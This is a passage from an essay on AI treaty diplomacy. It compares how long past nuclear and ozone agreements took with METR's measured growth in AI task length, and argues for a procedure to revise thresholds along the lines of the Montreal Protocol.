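A disaster could also make agreement harder. If a Chinese AI agent shut down hospitals in Texas, members of Congress would probably call for sanctions before they called for a treaty. The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 did no damage, yet it led the US secretary of state to postpone a visit to Beijing. A crisis is more likely to help if both countries suffer, or if neither can plausibly blame the other.

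Having a text ready also helps. Governments could act quickly after Chernobyl partly because IAEA experts had written guidelines the year before on warning neighbours about radiation. The Financial Stability Board likewise grew out of an existing forum. The definitions and reporting forms a coalition works out today may therefore matter more later than its initial membership suggests.

### Can diplomacy keep up?

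Critics of the nuclear model say that AI will change too much while diplomats talk. Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and the IAEA's Statute came into force about 43 months later. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would double about 12 times in 43 months and a little over three times in Guterres's year.

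The table shows the same calculation for two other processes. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, the slow end of the range the UN Scientific Panel cites.

| Process | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Chernobyl to the convention on early warning | 5 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Guterres's deadline | 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
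| From Eisenhower's speech to the IAEA's Statute | 43 | about 4,000 times | about 70 times |
| From the UN's inspection order for Iraq to the Additional Protocol | 73 | over 1 million times | about 1,400 times |

The best public models in METR's tests succeeded about half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. Ten times that length is 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 4,000 times that length is more than 50 years of full-time work.

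Those last figures show why this is an illustration and not a forecast. Nobody knows whether the trend will last another year, let alone six, and the two columns differ by a factor of more than 50 for the IAEA. METR's tasks also come mostly from software, and a model that can work for twice as long is not twice as dangerous. The diplomatic timescale is just as uncertain. Governments had settled the text of the IAEA's Statute by October 1956, after about 34 months, and spent the rest of the time ratifying it. Counting from the Baruch Plan would give 11 years.

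The comparison is still a good reason not to write today's thresholds into a treaty, since they could be outdated before national parliaments approve it. Negotiators could instead agree on a procedure for changing the thresholds.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up a chemical's phase-out for every member, provided that most of the developed countries and most of the developing countries voting agree. The United States and China both belong to the treaty, but they would find it much harder to accept such a rule for AI, because a vote could tighten limits on their leading companies, whereas chemical firms could sell substitutes for the gases they gave up.
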